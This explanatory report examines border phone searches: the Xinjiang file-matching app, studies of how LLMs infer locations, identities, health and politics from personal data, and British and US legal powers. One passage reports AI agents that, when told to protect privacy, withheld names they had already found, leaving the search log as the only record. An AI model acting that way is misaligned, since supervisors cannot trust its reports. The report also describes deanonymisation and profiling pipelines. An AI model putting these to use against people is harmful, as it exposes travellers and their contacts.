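Police in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, used a much simpler technique than the German office, on a far larger scale. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) analyses a leaked police database that lists about 50,000 photo, audio and video files the authorities considered "violent and terrorist". Police forced residents to install an app that compared the files on their phones with the fingerprints on this list. Nearly all of the list also appears in a second app, which police installed on travellers' phones at border crossings.

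Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the residents' app carried out nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. It recorded about 11,000 matches, involving just over 1,000 different files, on about 1,400 phones. That is roughly one phone in 860. Human Rights Watch sorted the matched files by their names and the police's own labels:

| Content | Share of matched files | Share of flagged phones |
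|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Islamic religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome material | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political material | not given | 6% |
| Not identifiable | 28% | 48% |

The shares of phones add up to more than 100% because one phone could hold several kinds of file.

The best-known result, 57%, is the share of files that were religious, though it is easy to misread as the share of flagged people who had only religious material. Only 12% of the flagged phones, about 170, held any religious files. These files included readings of all 114 chapters of the Quran, so a few phones with complete recordings could account for a large part of the 57%. Violent or gruesome files were far more common on the flagged phones, but they were not necessarily connected with terrorism in Xinjiang, and some of those on the list showed killings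 by Mexican drug cartels.

About 56 phones, or one in 21,000 of those searched, held a file that Human Rights Watch could identify as a call for violence. The true number may be higher, because nearly half of the flagged phones held files that the group couldn't identify.

The software probably misidentified very few files. It looked for exact matches, so any recording of the Quran that it reported was almost certainly on the phone. The problem was the list of files it searched for, which also included Uyghur-language broadcasts by Radio Free Asia, a documentary about the Tiananmen Square protests, wedding songs and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria. A correct match with any of these could still bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

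Human Rights Watch had earlier obtained a list of more than 2,000 people held in a political education camp in Aksu, another part of Xinjiang. About 10% were there because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such material. A former detainee described a 60-year-old man who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. The man received a six-year sentence and his daughter a three-year one.

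Accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed this problem, because they compare the app's matches with the list and treat the list as correct. The problem is smaller for child abuse images, since possessing them is generally a crime and reviewers can check each image against a legal definition. A list of "extremist" files depends much more on the judgement of whoever compiles it. An outsider assessing such a system would have to examine the files on the list, which police seldom publish.

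## What can newer models infer that an officer could not?

The app in Urumqi could find only files on a preset list, whereas an LLM can process every message on a phone and infer things the owner never stated, such as where they live or whether they are ill. A skilled investigator could work out most of the same things, given enough time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) make this point about unmasking anonymous internet users. Their models used clues that an investigator would also recognise, but at far lower cost. Where the law lets officers search a phone without suspicion, the time it took to read one was probably the main reason most of its contents went unread.

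### The limit that reading time used to set

Hall, the Independent Reviewer, wrote in his report on 2024 that the risk of overusing Schedule 7 is "mainly mitigated by capacity", because ports have a limited number of counter-terrorism officers. He wrote that long downloads also discourage overuse, because detaining someone beyond the first hour brings more paperwork. Of about 2,500 examinations in the UK that year, 37% ended within an hour and only 7% lasted five hours or more.

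An officer can't read much of a phone in the time available. The phone in the Texas sheriff's testimonial held 200,000 messages, which would take about 111 hours to skim at two seconds each. An officer who did nothing else for the full six hours of a Schedule 7 examination would get through 10,800, or about 5%. In practice, officers read a few conversations or search for keywords, and nobody reads the rest, even if the law allows it.

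The computation a model needs to read the messages depends on the number of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. If each message takes 30 tokens, including the sender's name and the time, the phone's 200,000 messages come to 6 million tokens. Software might split these into 60 batches of 100,000 tokens and have the model write a 1,000-token summary of each.

| | Officer | Model |
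|---|---|---|
| Work | 200,000 messages at two seconds each | 6 million tokens read, 60,000 written |
| Time | About 111 hours | About an hour if each batch takes a minute, or a few minutes if the batches run together |
| Cost | About $3,300 at $30 an hour | About $6 to $63 |

The model's cost assumes a price of $1 to $10 per million tokens read, and five times as much per million written. Prices vary between models and change often, and voice messages or a second pass would add to the bill. But even at the top of that range, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 50 before the officer became the cheaper reader. (The officer might still be the better one.)

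Even with AI, somebody still has to stop the traveller and copy the phone. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) warned that phones with a terabyte of storage threaten officers' ability to finish a search within six hours. Copying a full terabyte in that time would take a steady 46 megabytes a second and leave no time to examine the data. So models may not greatly increase the number of phones that officers search, but they can make each search much deeper. If police kept a download that nobody had time to read in 2024, a model could also read it in 2027.

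### Where a photo was taken

Many photos on a phone carry coordinates, which software can map without inferring anything. Models become useful for images without coordinates, such as screenshots, pictures from apps that strip them out, and photos taken with location turned off.

In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two recent general-purpose models on public photos. On 5,000 street-level images, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol for 58%. On 4,536 Flickr photos, Gemini placed 24% within a kilometre of the true location and GPT placed 17%. The researchers didn't test people on the same photos. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate study in which o3, an older OpenAI model, located privacy-sensitive photos far more accurately than non-experts did.

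How well a model can tell where a photo was taken depends heavily on the kind of photo. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, which did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. The photos on a traveller's phone are probably more like those posts.

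Jiang and colleagues mainly examined a flaw in the usual tests of specialised location software, which compares a photo with a large reference collection. Most test photos came from photographers who had other pictures in that collection, so the software was partly recognising the photographer instead of the place. One program, GeoRanker, placed 25% of the Flickr photos within a kilometre of where they were taken when the collection included the same photographers' other pictures, and 12% when it didn't.

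The 25% is inflated for a researcher, but it may be the better guide to what such software could do with a camera roll, although the experiment didn't test one. An agency that has copied a whole phone has hundreds of other pictures by the same person, many with coordinates, which is what the researchers removed. Relying on those pictures can also cause errors, because software that recognises someone's camera and habits could place a holiday picture in their home town.

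### Who is behind an account

An officer rarely needs AI to find the owner's accounts, because the phone is usually logged in to them. It is harder to identify other people who appear in the phone's data, such as someone in a group chat who is listed only by a nickname.

In the 2000s, researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers, but they needed neatly structured data and a program written for the purpose. Lermen and colleagues instead used ordinary posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They used an LLM to remove names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

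Another of their experiments started from known people, as a border search does, and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An LLM summarised each account, embedding search produced a shortlist of 100, one model picked the likeliest match, and a stronger model checked it and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. Both experiments used people who had openly linked their accounts, and the researchers acknowledge that such people are probably easier to find than average.

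Private conversations are a harder test. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews about work from public facts about real people, then asked 15 combinations of models and settings to identify the people. The best five got 47–48% right. Two of those five used models with downloadable weights, which an agency could run on its own computers without sending the data to an AI company. For six of the combinations, answers the model marked as high-confidence were right 89–97% of the time, so a user could discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only those answers.

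When Wen and Li tested 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true success rate may be higher, because nobody outside the project knows who all the interviewees were, and some correct guesses may have gone unverified. The comparison with the synthetic interviews is also uneven, because the people behind those all had public web pages. Still, the lower figure is a good reason not to expect 47% for the contacts on a traveller's phone, many of whom have hardly any public presence.

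Search histories resemble the data on a phone. In 2006, the internet company AOL released its users' searches with numbers in place of names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, chose 40 of these histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an AI agent with web access. The agent identified ten people, whom the researchers confirmed from public evidence. The researchers picked promising histories, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to search histories in general. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or family trouble.

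Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix experiment. Given two slightly altered film ratings and 1,000 candidates, GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the old program and 53% for Claude 4.5. In a separate controlled test, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the instructions asked only for ordinary analysis. An officer who asks for a summary could therefore receive an identification they did not request.

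### Health, religion and sexuality

In the most relevant experiment on health, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*) asked each of 251 volunteers for ten of their own photos and the truth about 12 personal attributes, including health, daily routine, income and personality type. One set of AI agents examined the photos one at a time and in groups of three, and another combined the clues and asked follow-up questions. For comparison, 50 educated adults studied the photos of 50 volunteers and could use search engines.

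With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system scored 90.5% on average, compared with 75.5% for the people. On the three health attributes (hygiene, routine and general health), the system scored 89.8% and the people 78.9%. The system took under three and a half minutes per volunteer, while the people took eleven and a half.

These scores need some discounting. The researchers had told the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes, so every set contained clues, and some volunteers substituted similar pictures from public sources. Many of the scores measure how close an answer was to the correct one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers on vaguer attributes, including those from its own system. "General health" is also much less specific than a diagnosis. The researchers noticed that models tended to overestimate people's social and economic class, which could matter to an immigration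 officer assessing whether a visitor could afford the trip.

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether models can infer religion or sexuality, and neither did the other recent experiments with photos or identities. Older research found that everyday tastes, such as in music, correlate with both, but the base-rate problem applies here too. If 50 of 1,000 travellers are gay and a model correctly classifies 90% of each group, gay and straight, about two-thirds of the people it labels gay will be straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, people wrongly labelled gay could be in as much danger as those labelled correctly.

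On a real phone, an agency often wouldn't need to infer such things, because a reminder from a cancer clinic, a prayer-time app or a dating profile shows them explicitly. Officers missed these facts mostly because they had no reason to open that app or scroll back to that message. A model that processes everything on the phone will come across them anyway.

### Politics

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that both models it tested could reliably identify people's political alignment from public discussions that weren't explicitly political. Those discussions came from online forums, where people argue with strangers. Private messages to relatives or tradespeople may contain fewer clues.

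Models can infer something about people's politics even from the adverts they have seen online. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model given the adverts from a single browsing session guessed the person's preferred political party correctly 32% of the time, compared with 25% for human judges. With more sessions the model reached 41.6%, but it was still wrong more often than right. Guesses of that quality can help a campaign that sends out a million leaflets, but they are too unreliable for an officer who has to decide about one traveller.

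### Relationships and people who never crossed a border

Software can already count who writes to whom. An LLM can also describe what the messages suggest about the relationship, for instance that two people are lovers, that one owes the other money, or that they have fallen out. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a case study in which GPT-4 extracted names, phone numbers, email addresses and times from phone data, and software linked them in a graph. Such a graph could support inferences about relationships, but the case study did not test those inferences.

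The photo collection in *PhotoBench* (2026) is unusually close to a real camera roll. It consists of complete albums bought from consenting people, with the metadata and a record of the social relations in them. But it was built to test whether software can find the picture a user asks for. Participants could flag sensitive content, and experts removed or masked highly private images, so the albums lack some of what would matter most in a phone search.

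All these inferences extend to people who never met the officer, because the phone also holds messages that other people wrote. The traveller's sister may have written about a miscarriage, or a colleague about leaving her husband. An officer who was short of time and interested in the traveller would have scrolled past both. A model can write a profile of every contact on the phone with little more computation than it needs to read the messages once.

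Profiles of contacts are also likely to be less accurate than profiles of the owner. The model sees only what the contact wrote to one person, which may be all jokes or all complaints. The contact probably doesn't know about the search, so they can't correct a mistake. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of LLMs, warns that people can use the models to extract sensitive facts about bystanders, and finds that only 5.8% of published work dealt with indirect inference of personal attributes.

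### From many phones to a map of a community

A conversation exists on at least two phones, and an agency needs to copy only one of them. If officers copy a share *p* of the phones in a community, chosen at random, the chance that they hold a given conversation among *m* members is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If officers copy one phone in 20, they will hold about 10% of the conversations between two people, but 79% of the group chats with 30 members. These figures assume that officers choose phones at random and that each phone still contains the chat. In practice, officers don't choose at random. If they concentrate on flights from one country, they could copy one phone in 20 among its emigrants while searching a tiny fraction of all travellers.

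CBP has said that it wants software to find patterns across many people's messages. Once the copies are in one place, a model can use the overlapping chats to infer who organises the protests, who leads the prayers and who has stopped speaking to whom. Officers may have examined each traveller for a separate reason, or for none, but the combined data can describe a whole community, including the majority of members they never stopped.

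A new phone may hold a year of photos and messages, while the online accounts linked to it may hold ten years' worth. CBP forbids its officers from deliberately using the phone to access data in those accounts, but the British government has proposed letting Schedule 7 officers extract it.

More material tends to make inference easier, up to a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62% when Liu and colleagues gave it five photos of a person and 80% when they gave it ten, but an eleventh made hardly any difference. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match film fans across different Reddit forums, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

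### The Independent Reviewer's warning

In his report on 2023, Hall thought it plausible that machine learning could, now or later, produce accurate insights about ethnicity and health, including pregnancy, and plausible ones about sexuality, marriage and political leanings. He also recalled that a panel advising Britain's surveillance regulator had noted in 2018 that AI could draw "highly personal insights from apparently bland data".

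Hall was describing what seemed plausible rather than reporting measurements, and the later experiments only partly support him. The photo study fits his expectation about health, subject to the caveats above. The advert study supports his point about bland data, but not the hope that the inferences would be accurate. He also cautioned against assuming that such techniques are useful for counter-terrorism. Knowing that a traveller is pregnant or votes for the Greens doesn't help an officer decide whether they are a terrorist.

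Almost all the evidence comes from public posts, selected photos or synthetic text. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for studying how LLMs infer personal attributes. Models have done worse in the few tests on phone data. In one, Das and colleagues got dozens of unsupported claims about a phone with nothing to report. A model that invents events from file names could also invent an illness from a pharmacy receipt.

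Investigators may also use models more narrowly than the technology allows. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method by Kim and colleagues for analyzing messages from seized phones when the law leaves little time. It searches for keywords such as "drugs", then passes each hit to an LLM with about 40 lines on either side. The model doesn't receive most of the phone's contents, so it can't infer much about the owner's health or marriage.

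Agencies probably lag behind the best models because buying and approving software takes time, but this offers limited protection, since Liu and colleagues got their results with a model from early 2025. Those results don't show whether any border agency makes such inferences. CBP's published examples of what it wants from analysis software don't mention health, religion or sexuality, and neither do press accounts of ICE's phone-data tool. But an agency could acquire sensitive inferences without planning to, if an officer asked a general-purpose model to summarise a phone's contents and the summary mentioned a pregnancy.

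An agency could instruct the model to leave such things out. Wen and Li tested a similar safeguard by telling their agents to protect privacy, and correct identifications fell from 75% to 22% on the interviews in that test. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already found it during its search. A supervisor would have to read the agent's search log as well as its answer to know what it had found about a traveller.

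## When may British officers search a phone?

The suspicion a British officer needs before searching a traveller's phone depends on the purpose of the search. Police looking for terrorists or people working for hostile states need no suspicion. Immigration officers looking for information about people smugglers need reasonable grounds to suspect that a phone may contain it, but they don't have to suspect the phone's owner of anything. The thresholds are the same whether an officer or an AI model reads the messages.

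### Searches without suspicion

Schedule 7 does not require suspicion because it tests the officer's purpose, which must be to find out whether the traveller appears to be involved in terrorism. An officer who used the power purely to look for drugs would be misusing it, even with good grounds to suspect them. Police can still act on other crimes they come across. Hall, the Independent Reviewer, notes that they can disrupt a suspected terrorist by prosecuting them for something else they find, such as child abuse images.

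Schedule 3 to the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 works in much the same way. Parliament passed it the year after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Counter-terrorism police use it to determine whether a traveller is engaged in hostile activity, according to the government's 2025 *Consultation and Draft Codes*. An act counts as hostile activity if it is carried out on behalf of another state, or in its interests, and either is a serious crime or threatens national security or related economic interests. The traveller need not be aware of the activity, so police could examine a courier who doesn't know what is on the memory stick in their bag.

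Like Schedule 7, Schedule 3 requires people to answer questions and hand over information, including passcodes, and it has the same six-hour limit. Under Schedule 7, travellers must also show a passport or other proof of identity on request, according to Police Scotland's *Examination under Schedule 7*. Wilful refusal under Schedule 7 carries up to three months in prison, a fine of up to £2,500, or both, and Schedule 3 has a matching offence.

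These powers mostly apply to people at ports and in the Northern Irish border area. Since 2022, police have also been able to use Schedule 7 inland on people who recently arrived by small boat or hidden in a vehicle.

### Phones of people who arrive irregularly

Sections 22 to 29 of the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025, which came into force on 5 January 2026, created the power that officers use at Manston. It covers people who entered without the permission they needed, or arrived without a required visa or electronic travel authorisation, and who have not since received permission to stay. The information must concern offences of either assisting unlawful immigration or helping asylum seekers, for gain, to enter.

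The "reasonable grounds" test is easier to meet than it may sound. An officer must reasonably suspect that the person has an item that may store relevant information, meaning information that may relate to a past or future offence. Small-boat crossings almost always have an organiser, and passengers may well have used their phones to contact that person, so an officer could plausibly meet the test for nearly every passenger with a phone. The Home Office's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2025) guidance does require officers to decide each case individually and record their reasons, and it warns against an arbitrary increase in seizures. How much this restrains officers will depend on whether they ever decide against seizing a phone.

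Officers may ask for the passcode but, unlike under Schedule 7, the person has no duty to give it and commits no offence by refusing. Officers must not imply that refusal will have consequences. If the person refuses, the officer has to decide whether the information likely to be on the phone justifies the cost and delay of sending the phone to a laboratory.

Britain has a general law for compelling people to disclose passwords, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. A disclosure notice under the Act usually requires a judge's permission, and disobeying one can bring two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse images. The Home Office guidance on the phones of people arriving by small boat doesn't rely on this law.

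Officers may search a person for a phone only once per arrival. They may look in the person's mouth and make them take off a coat, jacket or gloves, but no other clothing. Police and National Crime Agency officers need approval from an inspector, or someone of equivalent grade, to search the person, seize the phone and examine its contents. Immigration officers need no such approval, although they are the most likely to meet people at a processing centre.

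The 2025 Act is stricter than Schedule 7 about copying. Officers may examine anything on the phone, but they may copy and keep only information that relates, or may relate, to the smuggling offences. This limit is hard to apply in practice because officers often have to copy the whole phone first. It also gives automated sorting some legal significance, because if officers use a model to select messages that may concern a smuggler, its errors affect what the Home Office keeps.

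| | Schedule 7 | Schedule 3 | 2025 Act, sections 22–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officers look for | Involvement in terrorism | Hostile activity for another state | Information about people smuggling |
| Suspicion required | None | None | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has a device that may hold such information |
| Who it covers | Travellers at ports and in the Northern Irish border area, and some recent arrivals inland | Travellers at ports and in the Northern Irish border area | People who arrived irregularly and have no permission to stay |
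| Passcode | Refusal is an offence | Refusal is an offence | Voluntary |
| Limit on the examination | Six hours | Six hours | None, because the Act gives no power to question people |
| Time to examine the phone | Seven days | Seven days | As long as officers consider necessary |

### The 2024 figures

Police examined 2,401 people under Schedule 7 at ports in Great Britain in 2024, and detained 1,516 of them, or 63%. Police must detain anyone they examine for more than an hour, and can take photographs, fingerprints and DNA from people they detain. Across the UK, they took at least one of these from 1,450 of the 1,568 people they detained.

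Hall has also published the lengths of examinations for the first time. These are the figures for the whole UK, with shares worked out from the counts:

| Length of examination | Number in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 918 | 37% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 259 | 10% |
| 2 to 3 hours | 394 | 16% |
| 3 to 4 hours | 428 | 17% |
| 4 to 5 hours | 262 | 10% |
| 5 to 6 hours | 168 | 7% |
| Data entry errors | 72 | 3% |
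| Total | 2,501 | 100% |

Hall's table shows that examinations lasting under an hour are by far the most common. He writes that three to four hours is now the most common length, but this is true only of the 1,511 examinations known to have lasted an hour or more.

That number is very close to the number of people detained, so police seem to detain few people whose examinations end within the hour. Police now detain a much larger share of the people they examine. In 2018, they detained 1,836 of 11,876, or about 15%. But the number of people detained has fallen slightly since then, because police now examine far fewer people (they carried out 35,004 examinations in 2014). Police may have cut back mainly on short examinations, or the remaining ones may have become longer as phones take longer to copy. Hall favours the second explanation, but there are no earlier figures on the length of examinations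 to test it.

About a quarter of those examined in Great Britain were Asian, 22% were white and 19% were Arab. These figures don't show how likely each group was to be stopped, because nobody has published the ethnic make-up of all travellers. Police went on to detain about two-thirds of the people examined in each of these three groups.

### What the Crime and Policing Act 2026 changes

At present, Schedule 7 doesn't let officers log in to a traveller's accounts from another computer. Section 178 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 would let police extract information from online accounts accessed through the phone before the search began. It adds the same power to Schedule 3.

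The section lets police extract information from a phone only while they are holding it. They may extract only what was accessible when the search or examination began, so they may not extract an email that arrives the next day. A more senior officer who took no direct part in questioning the traveller or taking the phone must authorise the extraction. That officer need only outrank the constable who receives the authorisation, so a sergeant could approve a constable's request.

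Hall had warned Parliament about the proposal while it was still a bill. In the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Note on Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), he pointed out that someone who opens Gmail on a phone could expose their entire account, and someone who syncs photographs could expose all their photographs in iCloud. He asked what would prevent excessive copying, how police would protect journalists' and lawyers' material, and whether passing through a port justified losing so much privacy.

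The enacted text settles these questions only in part. An officer who opens an account may examine it only to decide what to extract, but section 178 doesn't require any suspicion or limit extraction to particular dates, people or subjects. It extends Schedule 3's existing protections for confidential material to some of the information police keep from online accounts. It adds no equivalent for Schedule 7, so that protection would have to come from the code of practice, which Hall expects the government to amend.

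Under section 238 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, police will be able to keep the phone itself for seven days. A more senior, uninvolved officer will be able to extend this by up to seven more, also without needing suspicion. The extension isn't automatic, although many summaries say that police will be able to keep the phone for 14 days instead of seven. A traveller could be without their phone for two weeks, along with the boarding passes, contacts and emails stored on it. The extension would also give police up to twice as long to use the new power over online accounts, because that power lasts while they hold the phone.

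Section 238 also lets an officer authorise another person to copy the phone, and section 178 has a similar rule for online accounts. Neither section limits this to police staff, so the person could be an outside contractor, and neither mentions AI.

It is unclear whether these powers are in force yet. Under section 255 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, they start on a date the government sets by regulations. On 26 July 2026, the official text still marked both as not in force. The government issued a second set of commencement regulations on 27 August, but TSO's *Daily List no. 167* (2026), a catalogue of new official publications, gives only their title, which doesn't show which sections they bring into force.

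By contrast, section 84 took effect as soon as the Act became law. It lets customs officers scan a phone for known child abuse images if they reasonably suspect it contains such images. Officers could already make travellers hand over a device, and can now make them unlock it too. According to the government's Crime and Policing Act 2026 factsheet, refusing without a reasonable excuse can lead to arrest, seizure and a full forensic download. If the scan finds a match, the officer running it receives an alert but doesn't see the image.

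In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. According to the factsheet, 70% produced useful intelligence, and a third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection. A scan that detects only known child abuse images could hardly have produced the other two-thirds, so the officers presumably looked at more than the scan results. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how well the scan works on its own.

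### Is it lawful to search without suspicion?

Sylvie Beghal brought the main challenge to Schedule 7. Police stopped her at East Midlands Airport in 2011 after she visited her husband, who was in custody in France for terrorism offences. She refused to answer most of their questions, which is an offence, and pleaded guilty. In *Beghal v DPP* (2015), the Supreme Court voted four to one to reject her argument that the power breached her human rights. According to Hall's summary, the court accepted that an island nation's ports are natural places to identify and deter terrorists.

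The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 2019, holding that the power breached Beghal's right to private life because the law contained too few safeguards against abuse. The lack of a suspicion requirement did not by itself make the power unlawful, but it made police decisions harder to challenge. The court considered the law as it stood in 2011, when an examination could last nine hours. Parliament had since cut the limit to six hours and required formal detention after the first hour. The court did not rule on the amended law, so examination without suspicion remains lawful in Britain. Neither court had to decide how far officers may go in analysing a phone, because the case was about questioning.

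### Passcodes and the reason for the stop

Muhammad Rabbani, international director of the campaign group Cage, refused to unlock his devices at Heathrow in 2016. He said they held confidential material from a man who alleged torture. A magistrates' court convicted him of obstructing the examination and gave him a conditional discharge. In 2018, the High Court upheld the conviction and confirmed that police may demand passcodes under Schedule 7.

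Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, the anti-Islam activist known as Tommy Robinson, also refused to give police his passcode when they stopped him at the Channel Tunnel terminal in Folkestone in July 2024. He too said his phone held confidential material, in his case journalistic. But a judge at Westminster Magistrates' Court acquitted him in November 2025, concluding that police had probably stopped him for his political beliefs, which is not a lawful reason.

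The two results are compatible. A traveller has to give up a passcode during a lawful examination, and an examination isn't lawful if the officer chose the traveller for a forbidden reason. The acquittal doesn't bind other courts, because magistrates' courts don't set precedent. It is also little help to a traveller who is asked for a passcode, who can't know why the officer chose them and would find out only at trial whether refusing was a crime.

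Hall has also criticised the police's use of the power in 2023, when officers in London stopped Ernest Moret, a French publisher, and arrested him after he refused to give his passcodes. Hall writes that every ports officer he has spoken to since his report on the case was familiar with it. That may restrain officers as much as a court ruling would.

### Journalists' material

In 2013, police stopped David Miranda at Heathrow and held him for nearly nine hours. He was helping his partner, the journalist Glenn Greenwald, by carrying encrypted files from the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. In 2016, the Court of Appeal ruled that the stop was lawful and proportionate, given the danger that disclosing the files might pose to national security.

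Miranda won on a broader point. The court declared Schedule 7 incompatible with freedom of expression where it affected journalistic material, because the law lacked adequate safeguards, such as prior approval by a judge or another independent body. The declaration left the power in force but put pressure on the government to change the law. Under the current code, someone independent of the examination normally sifts such material before the examining officer sees it. When police use AI on the phone, this protection works only if they also keep the material from the model until the sift is over. Otherwise, an AI summary could reveal a journalist's source even if no officer had opened the conversation.

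### The secret seizure policy

The Home Office suffered its clearest defeat over the seizure of phones from people arriving by small boat. During 2020, immigration officers took the phones of everyone who arrived this way, under an unpublished blanket policy. Three people, HM, MA and KH, challenged the policy. The Home Office at first denied that it existed, but later accepted that it had been unlawful.

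High Court judges Edis and Lane (2022) also had to decide whether immigration officers had any power to search people for phones in this way. The Home Office relied mainly on section 48 of the Immigration Act 2016, but the judges held that this power applied to searches of premises, not people. Officers had also demanded passcodes under threat of prosecution, without any legal basis. The Home Office now insists that officers must not imply any duty to provide a passcode, probably because of this case. It later paid compensation to some of those affected.

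Most of the judgment is about whether the law gave officers the power to search phones. Edis and Lane spent 54 of their 140 paragraphs on section 48 and only one on the right to private life. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on how much of a phone officers may examine when they have a valid power. Parliament has since given them such a power in the 2025 Act.

### Secret evidence

The most recent case concerns how much a traveller can learn about the reasons for a search. Police stopped Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who represents Hamas in its attempt to overturn its ban in Britain, at Holyhead port in August 2025. They seized his phone, downloaded its contents and began to examine them. He challenged the stop and everything that followed, and the court allowed the police and the government to rely on secret evidence. In such cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate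 sees the evidence and argues on the claimant's behalf, but generally can't discuss it with the claimant.

Ansari wanted at least an outline of the secret case so that he could answer it. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* reports that in 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain held that Ansari had no right to one if disclosing it would damage national security. The judge compared the seizure to a search under a warrant, which is a short-term intrusion and doesn't change a person's legal position. If the search led to a prosecution, the full protections of a criminal trial would apply. Separate safeguards covered any confidential communications with clients.

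This ruling decided only what the other side had to disclose, not whether the stop was lawful. The comparison with a warrant is also imperfect, because a judge has to approve a warrant in advance, while nobody outside the police approves a Schedule 7 search. Only the loss of the phone is short-term, since police may keep the copy for years and analyse it again with better software.

### Automated analysis and proportionality

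These leading cases concern the stop, the questions, the passcode, the seizure and the secrecy. None was decided on how software analyses a phone, though less prominent rulings may touch on it.

The nearest British precedent is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about live face recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. But the court did not accept that using the technology had been disproportionate.

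A challenge to AI analysis under Schedule 7 could follow the same route. Human rights law requires any interference with private life to be proportionate and to have a clear enough basis in law, with adequate safeguards. A traveller could argue that a general power to examine and copy phones is too vague to justify using a model to profile their beliefs, health and contacts. The government could reply that Parliament let police examine the whole phone, and that software only does this faster.

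If the legal basis were adequate, the court would consider proportionality. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would also work, and whether the benefits justify the harm. Preventing terrorism easily meets the first requirement, so a case would probably depend on the other three.

The usefulness of the analysis depends on its accuracy and on how rare the material is. Suppose that one in 100 of the 2,401 people examined in 2024 had terrorist material on their phones, and that police used a tool that flags 95% of such phones and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 23 phones correctly and 48 wrongly. Those flags might still help police who check each one carefully, but a flag would be a poor reason to detain someone. A court would need error rates from realistic tests to judge how much weight to give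 a flag.

To decide whether police could have used a less intrusive method, a court could ask why they didn't limit the model to certain dates, contacts or subjects, or examine the phone in stages. The German court that ruled on asylum seekers' phones in 2023 took a similar approach. Police could answer, sometimes correctly, that a narrow search would miss coded messages.

The final balance is the hardest to predict, because automation can make a search either less or more intrusive. The scan for child abuse images shows an officer only an alert, so it reveals far less than reading through the phone. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about mass interception in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), holding that the intrusion increases as the process moves from automatic collection towards examination by an analyst. A model that summarises someone's life can make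 a search more intrusive, because it gives the officer new personal information.

A traveller may also have trouble bringing such a case. Police don't have to tell travellers which software they ran on a phone, and if a model's output is part of the secret evidence, the traveller may never see it. The special advocate would then have to challenge the software's accuracy without being able to ask the phone's owner what the messages meant.

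## When may American officers search a phone?

In the United States, the suspicion an officer needs depends mainly on the method of the search, whereas in Britain it depends on the purpose. Every federal appeals court that has ruled on the question lets border officers look through a phone by hand without suspicion, but the courts disagree about forensic searches. None of the leading rulings concerns AI, which can let an officer search a whole phone without copying it.

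### The border-search exception

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Officers usually need a warrant, but courts recognise exceptions, and the one for borders is as old as the amendment. The Congress that proposed the amendment in 1789 also passed the country's first customs law, which let officials board ships they suspected of hiding goods. (That is better evidence for searches without a warrant than for searches without suspicion.)

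Courts distinguish routine border searches, which need no suspicion, from nonroutine ones, which do. Opening a suitcase is routine, and so is taking apart a car's fuel tank, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004). Nonroutine searches mostly involve the body. In *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985), officers held a woman for 16 hours to see whether she would pass smuggled drugs, and the Court required reasonable suspicion for the detention. The Court has never classified a search of property as nonroutine, but it has left open the possibility, for example for destructive searches.

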